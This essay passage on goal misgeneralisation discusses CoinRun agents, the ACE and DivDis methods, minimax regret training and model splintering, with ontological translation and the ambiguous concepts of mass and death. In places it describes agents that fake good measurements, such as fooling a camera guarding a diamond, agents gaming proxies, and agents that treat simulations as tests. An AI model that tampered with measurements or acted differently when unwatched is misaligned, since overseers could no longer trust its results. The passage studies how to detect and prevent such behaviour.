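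Teney and colleagues proposed an earlier method in 2021 that needs no unlabelled data. It trains many models on the labelled pictures and penalises any two whose answers are sensitive to the same changes in the input. With up to 96 models, it did better than DivDis on the four-part pictures. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the pictures, the method found only the digits.

### Two reward functions for one game

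Applied to an agent, the same approach would produce several hypotheses about the reward. Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that simplicity alone cannot recover a person's preferences. Armstrong later co-founded Aligned AI, and he and his colleagues tried to correct the *CoinRun* agents that run past the coin.

An agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with the coin in other places. It saved images from the first 50 time steps of each of these levels but received no reward. An early version of ACE compared the images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One gave a high value to reaching the right-hand end and the other to reaching the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels for another 100,000 time steps, with a candidate function in place of the real reward.

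The table shows how often each agent reached the coin in 50,000 further levels.

| Agent | Reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps to the right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Agent trained on the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| Agent trained on the coin function alone | 71.7% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than random movement to the right, because it usually got the coin just by running into it on the way. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the agent with the coin function went back to collect the coin. This difference supports the claim that the goal had changed. The success rates alone are weaker evidence, because they also depend on skill and only the agents using ACE had practised on levels with displaced coins. The paper gives a single rate for each agent, so it does not show how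 much the results depend on the random seed.

The environment gave the agent no new reward information in the new levels, as Armstrong and his colleagues stress, but a person still had to select the coin. That person looked at two images, each showing a situation to which one of the functions assigned a high value, and chose the one with the coin. This supplied only one bit of information, which the training data lacked. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, describes ACE as testing which objective better accounts for the new data. The new levels could show that there were two objectives to choose between, but they could not settle the choice, since they came without rewards and both objectives were compatible with them.

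Aligned AI treated ACE as proprietary in 2023, and the paper does not explain how the algorithm forms its two hypotheses, so the result is hard to check. The 2025 paper describes a version of ACE in full, with a patent pending, but for image and text classifiers rather than game-playing agents.

One of its experiments concerns an agent that earns reward for good measurements and may learn to tamper with them, for instance by fooling a camera that guards a diamond. On trusted data, which contains no tampering, "the measurements look good" and "the diamond is safe" are always true together. Daniels and colleagues used ACE to train one head for each, encouraging the heads to disagree only where the measurements looked good and the outcome was bad. On the diamond task, ACE separated real successes from faked ones almost as well as the best existing method, scoring within one percentage point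 of it. On a second task, which used generated stories, ACE did better than the simpler methods but not as well as the best. The best method learned from cases in which tampering had left inconsistent measurements, so ACE could be useful against an agent skilled enough to tamper without leaving inconsistencies.

### Serving several hypotheses at once

The agent trained on the average of the two reward functions did not need a human to choose between them. Its improvement over the standard agent was half that of the agent that pursued only the coin. Aligned AI calls this policy "prudent". In CoinRun, collecting the coin ends the level, so an agent serving both goals has to go to the right-hand end before coming back for the coin.

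It is less clear what a cautious agent should do when it cannot serve both goals. Suppose the drone has ten minutes of battery left at the coast, and each minute over the cows is worth 1 point on one hypothesis, while each minute over the grass is worth 1 point on the other. Any division of the time gives an average of 5 points, so the average gives no reason to prefer one plan. If the grass hypothesis happened to use a larger scale, say 60 points a minute, the drone would spend all its time over the grass. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores would divide the time equally in the first case, but it would also depend on the units. If training did not produce the intended goal as one of the hypotheses, averaging cannot protect it, and the agent will pursue two wrong goals.

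Classifiers can combine hypotheses in a similar way by averaging their predictions. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that adapt to new unlabelled pictures by adjusting some of their weights to make their predictions more confident. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy when one such method was run on blurred photographs with five seeds. All five runs ended at nearly the same confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

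Shamsi and colleagues then adapted several copies of the network at once, discouraged the copies from relying on the same parts of the input, and averaged their predictions. This improved on existing methods by about 1 to 4 percentage points. In one of the tests, averaging copies without discouraging this overlap accounted for 2.2 points. Averaging makes the result depend less on chance differences between runs, but it doesn't show which copy is right and, as with averaged reward models, it keeps any error the copies all share.

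### Training on the worst case

Developers who can produce new situations themselves, and know the right reward in them, have another option. They can search for the situations in which an agent does worst and train it there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a method of this kind. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the difference between the best possible expected score and its own:

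G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected score and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. In practice, one algorithm trains the agent while another, the adversary, keeps choosing levels on which the agent has high regret.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average score of 0.99. Its regret, the difference between the best possible score and its own, is 0 on those levels and 1 on the others, so an adversary can raise its average regret to 1 by choosing only levels with the cheese elsewhere. Regret is a better target for the adversary than a low score, because the score is also low in mazes where walls make the cheese unreachable. Regret is 0 in those mazes,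 since no policy could do better.

The paper proves two results. The first is that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, some policy within ε of the best possible training score will pursue the wrong goal after the shift. Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, this shows only that such a policy exists, not how likely training is to find it. The second is that any policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret will also be within ε of the best score after any shift to other levels of the same kind. When the agent can see the whole level, this holds because some policy is optimal on every level and so has no regret. The smallest possible maximum regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on each level and on any mixture of levels.

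The guarantee assumes that training succeeds, and in the experiments it did not always succeed. The experiments used three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner; in the second, it was usually on a dish; and in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. With ordinary training, agents learned the intended goal only once distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the first and third games, and about 1% in the second. In the first game, all the minimax methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method could alter levels as well as replay them, and it calculated the best possible score exactly. It did well in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

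Outside such simple mazes, it is usually impossible to calculate the best possible score. The more practical methods estimated it from the highest score that any version of the agent had achieved on that level. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom achieved a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so this estimate made their regret there look small, and the adversary neglected the levels that mattered. The method that could alter levels then did worse than ordinary training.

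The minimax methods also failed when no levels distinguished the two goals, unless their alterations could create some that did. The level generator must be able to produce such levels, and the reward must be correct on them, but the developers don't have to know in advance which levels they are. If the generator always put the coin at the right-hand end, the adversary could not find a level that separates the two goals.

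### Where the missing information comes from

Underspecification is a lack of information, so any method that resolves it needs additional information. Methods differ in how they reveal the alternative hypotheses and in what they use to choose between them.

| Method | What exposes the alternatives | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis, D-BAT and ACE for images | Unlabelled examples of the new situation | A few labels, or a person who inspects the heads |
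| ACE in CoinRun | 50 levels without rewards | A person who chooses between two images |
| Averaged rewards or predictions | Unlabelled examples of the new situation | Nothing, because a rule for caution serves all of them |
| Minimax regret | An adversary that searches for levels with high regret | The reward function, acting as judge |

Unlabelled data are usually the easiest of these to get, and the experiments with DivDis suggest that using them greatly reduces the number of labels a person has to provide. But the data have to come from a situation like the new one. Developers can photograph cows on a beach before they release a drone, but they can't collect examples of an agent's first real chance to act without oversight, and the agent may treat any simulation of it as a test.

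Choosing between the hypotheses also assumes that someone can give the right answer. This was easy with the coin because everyone involved knew what the game was meant to reward, but it would be impossible for a goal that has no correct label in the new situation.

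## When the concept behind a goal has broken down

In 1770, a chemist might have told an assistant to keep as much phlogiston as possible in a sample of tin. Chemists then believed that burning things released this substance, and that metals lost it when heat turned them to powder. The assistant could follow the order by keeping the tin away from air and flame, but modern chemistry has no phlogiston, so nobody can say how much of it a sample holds. The chemist had a dissolved goal, which is a goal stated in terms of a concept that a more accurate picture of the world no longer contains. A new situation may have no correct label under such a goal.

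### Concepts that come apart

Stuart Armstrong uses a broader term, model splintering. He explains it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone has built a goal. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argues that almost every human concept refers to a collection of features that usually occur together. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because someone whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive and their brain began to decay. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and have the patient out of bed the next day, so a police AI that kept the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths.

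The CoinRun agents' problem is also splintering in this broad sense, since the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. Armstrong places all such cases on a continuum from recognising a car in a new colour to adopting a new physics. Dissolved goals lie towards the physics end, because a new theory can remove the only concept in which anyone had stated the goal, whereas CoinRun's designers still knew what a coin was.

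Old concepts also differ in how many successors they have. Armstrong thinks mass and energy each have only one real successor in relativity. Temperature has at least two, because physicists define it through energy and entropy, while "hot" also describes how something feels. The air and fire of ancient Greek physics have no real successor, although some of the old theory's predictions still hold, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will sink.

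### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

When an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, the goal may no longer be well defined if the agent replaces that model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the model an ontology and the problem an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since the set of possible readings stays the same. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

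He proposes a translation instead. Let U be the agent's utility function, which gives a score to every state t in the old model. A map φ assigns to each state s of the new model a probability φ(t | s) of corresponding to each old state. The new score is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t).

To find φ, de Blanc looks for the map that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. This needs a second map, ψ, from old states back to new ones. The method tests a pair of maps as follows:

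1. Start with a state in the new model and use φ to translate it into the old one.
2. Predict with the old model what an action would do.
3. Translate the result back with ψ and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same for every state and action, and then in the opposite direction. Also compare what the two models predict the agent will see.

The best pair has the smallest total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions.

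De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program started from random maps between the old and new squares and improved them in small steps. Ten runs found several different solutions that no small step could improve. The best one matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle square had about an even chance of being the old second or third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

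Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square from the left. In a corridor of four squares, this is also the third from the right, but in a corridor of five those are different squares. De Blanc's map gives the second square from the left a score of 1 and the third from the right a score of 0.503. Whoever wrote the goal may have cared only about the distance from one end, but the map can't reflect that because it depends only on the structure of the two corridors.

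The measure of similarity is an inductive bias, because it makes the procedure prefer one translation over others that agree with everything the old goal covered. This is easy to check with a simplified measure, in which each square corresponds to exactly one square in the other corridor and we count how often a translated prediction is wrong. The table compares two ways of matching the squares.

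| | Ends matched with ends | Squares matched from the left |
|---|---|---|
| New squares 1 to 5 correspond to old squares | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 |
| Old squares 1 to 4 correspond to new squares | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Wrong predictions about moves, of 18 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong predictions about what the agent sees, of 9 | 0 | 1 |
| New squares that count as the right-hand end | 5 | 4 and 5 |

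If all errors count equally, the two translations tie. If errors about moves count more, matching from the left wins, and the agent may stop one step short of the wall. The original goal, "stand at the right-hand end", doesn't determine which kind of error matters more. De Blanc's own measure gives both translations an infinite penalty, because each sometimes gives zero probability to what actually happens. His solution therefore has to spread its probability over several squares.

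De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones. He also suggests dropping the distinction between an old and a new model. The agent would have a single model with scores for only some of its states, and would generalise to the rest. This is close to the position of a network whose training rewards cover only some of the situations it will meet.

### A kilogram at six-tenths of the speed of light

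Physics provides a case in which one can calculate exactly where the extensions of a goal separate. Hartry Field, a philosopher of language and science, discussed it in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His thesis, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) summarises it, is that "mass" in the mouths of Newtonians did not determinately refer to either of two quantities in relativity, but partially referred to both. One is rest mass, which an object has however fast it moves. The other is relativistic mass, which grows with speed:

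m_rel = m_rest / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the object's speed relative to the observer and c is the speed of light.

Suppose an engineer in 1890 builds a machine whose goal is to keep the mass of an object below 1 kg, and the object's rest mass is 0.9 kg. At the speed of an airliner, its relativistic mass differs from its rest mass by less than a billionth of a gram. Above about 0.44c, its relativistic mass exceeds 1 kg, so the object violates the goal if we extend the engineer's concept of mass to relativistic mass, but satisfies it if we extend the concept to rest mass. At 0.6c, for example, its relativistic mass is 1.125 kg.

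Each candidate keeps some of the properties that Newtonian physicists expected of mass.

| Newtonian expectation | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Every observer finds the same value | Yes | No |
| The total for the parts of an isolated system stays constant | No | Yes |
| Momentum equals mass times velocity | No | Yes |

Relativistic mass leads two to one, but a longer or differently chosen list could reverse the result. Physicists today usually mean rest mass by "mass", but that convention came after the engineer's order, so it isn't evidence of what the engineer meant.

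Field described an earlier case of the same kind in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, which are almost perfectly proportional at the Earth's surface. A 3 kg rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 1 kg rock on Earth but only about half its weight. Field holds that there is no fact about whether the Moon rock is "heavier" in the pre-Newtonian sense. A rock with both more mass and more weight than another is determinately heavier, because it is heavier whether the word means mass or weight. He adds that words in our best current theories may be indeterminate too, in ways we can't yet detect.

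### Labels as reports and labels as decisions

In CoinRun, the person who chose the picture of the coin reported a fact about what the designers had meant, and anyone who chose the wall would have been mistaken. The engineer of 1890 had no intention about objects moving at 0.6c and would not have seen a need for one. If we could show the engineer both candidates now, the engineer might decide between them on the spot. Kripke's sceptic would deny that even the designers of CoinRun had a fact to report, but people can still tell the difference between remembering what they meant and making up their minds.

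The same concept can produce both kinds of label. A nineteenth-century doctor who saw a patient's heart stop during surgery, and then saw the patient walk out of hospital a week later, would surely have denied that the patient had died. Permanence was part of the old concept, even if the definition did not mention it. Labeling this patient "alive" is therefore close to reporting what the concept already meant. But a patient's brain can permanently stop working while a ventilator keeps the heart beating. The old concept combined the loss of heartbeat with the loss of the person, and here one has happened without the other. Someone who labels this patient "dead" may be deciding how to use the word from now on.

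The difference affects how developers should treat disagreement. If nine people say the CoinRun designers meant the coin and one says they meant the wall, the one is probably wrong, and collecting more labels will make the answer more certain. If six people call the ventilated patient dead and four do not, the four are not necessarily wrong. More labels would measure opinion more precisely but would not reveal a right answer, so it matters who decides and whether they know they are deciding.

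In most of the trained agents studied, the concept behind the goal has not broken down. Cows, coins and cheese still exist after the shift, and the designers know which they wanted. Unlike de Blanc's agent, a trained network usually has no explicit utility function to translate, and it will act in the new situation whether or not anyone has noticed a crisis.

The resemblance is closer if one asks what the agent was pursuing instead of what its designers meant. While the coin was always at the right-hand end, the agent's rewards did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching that end. Training therefore did not settle which of the two was the agent's goal, and anyone who labels the goal later is making that choice for the first time. Language models are a mixed case, because developers state the intended values in human words such as "death", "harm" and "consent". A developer can correct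 the model by reporting what these words mean when people know how to apply them, but has the same difficulty as the model when the usual criteria for a word conflict.

### Does choosing an extension add values?

One answer is that it always does, because the old goal did not cover the new case. If the engineer's order fits both masses equally well, allowing or forbidding the 0.9 kg object at 0.6c adds a preference that the engineer did not have. *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* (Rivat, 2025) lends this some support. It proposes that a term refers only to things one can specify within the range where its theory makes accurate predictions. On this account, "atomic nucleus" in Rutherford's model of the atom referred to small, dense concentrations of charge but not to the individual neutrons inside them, which his experiments could not detect. Rivat discusses words, not goals, but a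 goal that uses a word from Newtonian physics would seem to have the same limit.

A critic could reply that the old goal must have covered the case, because either "mass" meant rest mass or it did not, even if nobody can ever find out which. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this view for vague words such as "rich". Field finds it "beyond belief", because it erases the difference between questions that we cannot answer and questions that have no answer. There are facts about the inside of a black hole even if we can never learn them, but it is hard to see what hidden fact about the engineer could settle whether "mass" meant rest mass. Even if Williamson were right, a developer who could not discover the fact would still have to choose without it.

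The claim that choosing always adds values fits the case of the ventilated patient well. Before ventilators existed, someone who wanted to prevent deaths had no reason to decide whether to keep a heart beating in a body whose brain had permanently stopped. Deciding now commits an agent either to spending effort on such patients or to letting their hearts stop. But the claim is too strong for heart surgery, where the old concept already favoured one answer.

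This suggests a second view, that choosing an extension adds no values if one already serves the goal's purpose best. Suppose the engineer wanted the object to stay below 1 kg to save metal. Rest mass is then the obvious choice, since speeding an object up doesn't require more metal. Suppose instead that the engineer set the limit so that a weak motor could change the object's motion. In relativity, the 0.9 kg object at 0.6c resists a sideways push as if it had a mass of 1.125 kg, but it resists a push along its direction of travel as if it had a mass of about 1.76 kg. Relativistic mass is therefore the right measure for steering, and a third quantity is right for speeding up or slowing down. The goal's purpose can settle which extension to use, and may even show that the right one was missing from the list. Armstrong sees the same difficulty in his own work, and thinks that getting the right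 extension among the candidates may be harder than picking it out.

Purposes are less helpful when people do not share them. Most people want to prevent deaths partly because death permanently ends someone's experience, which favours defining death by the brain. Someone who thinks that a living human body matters in itself will not accept that as the only purpose. A purpose can also support an extension that a goal's authors would have rejected. For example, Armstrong thinks the sentence "all men are created equal" leads fairly directly to votes for women, although he concedes that this may contradict what its authors intended. Accepting that extension means treating the principle as more important than how its authors applied it, which is a value judgement.

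The old word's referent might also favour a particular extension. Norton (2010) argues in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that a word can keep its referent through a change of theory if there is no other candidate nearby. If coins weigh about 5 g each and a bag of them weighs 51 g, the bag contains ten coins, because it can't contain 10.2. Similarly, he argues, Newtonian and relativistic physics assign the same mass to the Moon and so refer to the same property, even though they give conflicting descriptions of it.

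This explains why the change of theory did not make Newtonians wrong about everything they weighed, but it gives no way to choose between two candidates that are both close. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov considers it "exceedingly obvious" that relativity contains two masses. If he is right, Armstrong's claim that mass has one real successor is too simple.

Including more of the original circumstances can help. Hao argues in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that a description of what a term refers to can stay exactly true through a change of theory if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. The engineer presumably determined mass by weighing objects at rest on a balance. If "mass" means what a balance shows for an object at rest on it, the moving object has a mass of 0.9 kg and satisfies the goal. But this works only if being at rest was part of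 what the engineer meant. Weighing objects at rest may just have been convenient, and both masses agree with every reading the engineer took. The original circumstances don't help decide whether the ventilated patient is dead, because doctors had never observed a body in that state.

A third view is that the answer depends on how much the candidates share. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that theoretical terms are imprecisely defined, but that this does not normally matter because their reference is usually still determinate. Where it isn't, he recommends tightening the definition. If the engineer's machine only encounters objects slower than a tenth of the speed of light, the two masses differ by at most about 0.5%. The extensions then differ only over objects with a rest mass between roughly 0.995 and 1 kg, so choosing one adds very little. At 0.6c, they differ over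 all objects with a rest mass between 0.8 and 1 kg.

This view fits the examples better than the other two, but the share of cases on which the candidates agree is not enough to measure how much their values differ. Definitions of death based on the heart and on the brain agree about the great majority of people who die. The exceptions include patients in operating theatres and intensive care, where the choice of definition can decide whether someone gets a transplant or stays on a ventilator.

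A capable agent can also make the disagreements more common. Franklin and colleagues connect splintering with Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. An agent that selects for a proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the real goal. An agent told to minimise the number of hearts that stop might keep bodies on ventilators indefinitely, creating many more cases where the two definitions disagree. So even if the candidates largely agree when developers write the goal, they may not agree after a powerful agent has pursued it.

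Even the choice of a procedure can add values. In Armstrong's example, a programmer writes software that treats list articles as likely clickbait. "Clickbait" means something that attracts attention in a way that is bad for the reader, so the rule contains a value judgement that the programmer may not notice. The same can happen when someone chooses how much weight a translation method gives to errors about moves compared with errors about what the agent sees.

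Armstrong suggests that an agent can often be conservative and try to satisfy all the plausible extensions at once. This works well for the engineer's machine. Relativistic mass is never smaller than rest mass, so keeping relativistic mass below 1 kg satisfies both versions of the goal, though it rules out some objects that one version would allow. For death, the same rule would forbid an agent to let either the heart or the brain stop. The agent would have to refuse heart surgery that involves stopping the heart, even for a patient who will die without it.
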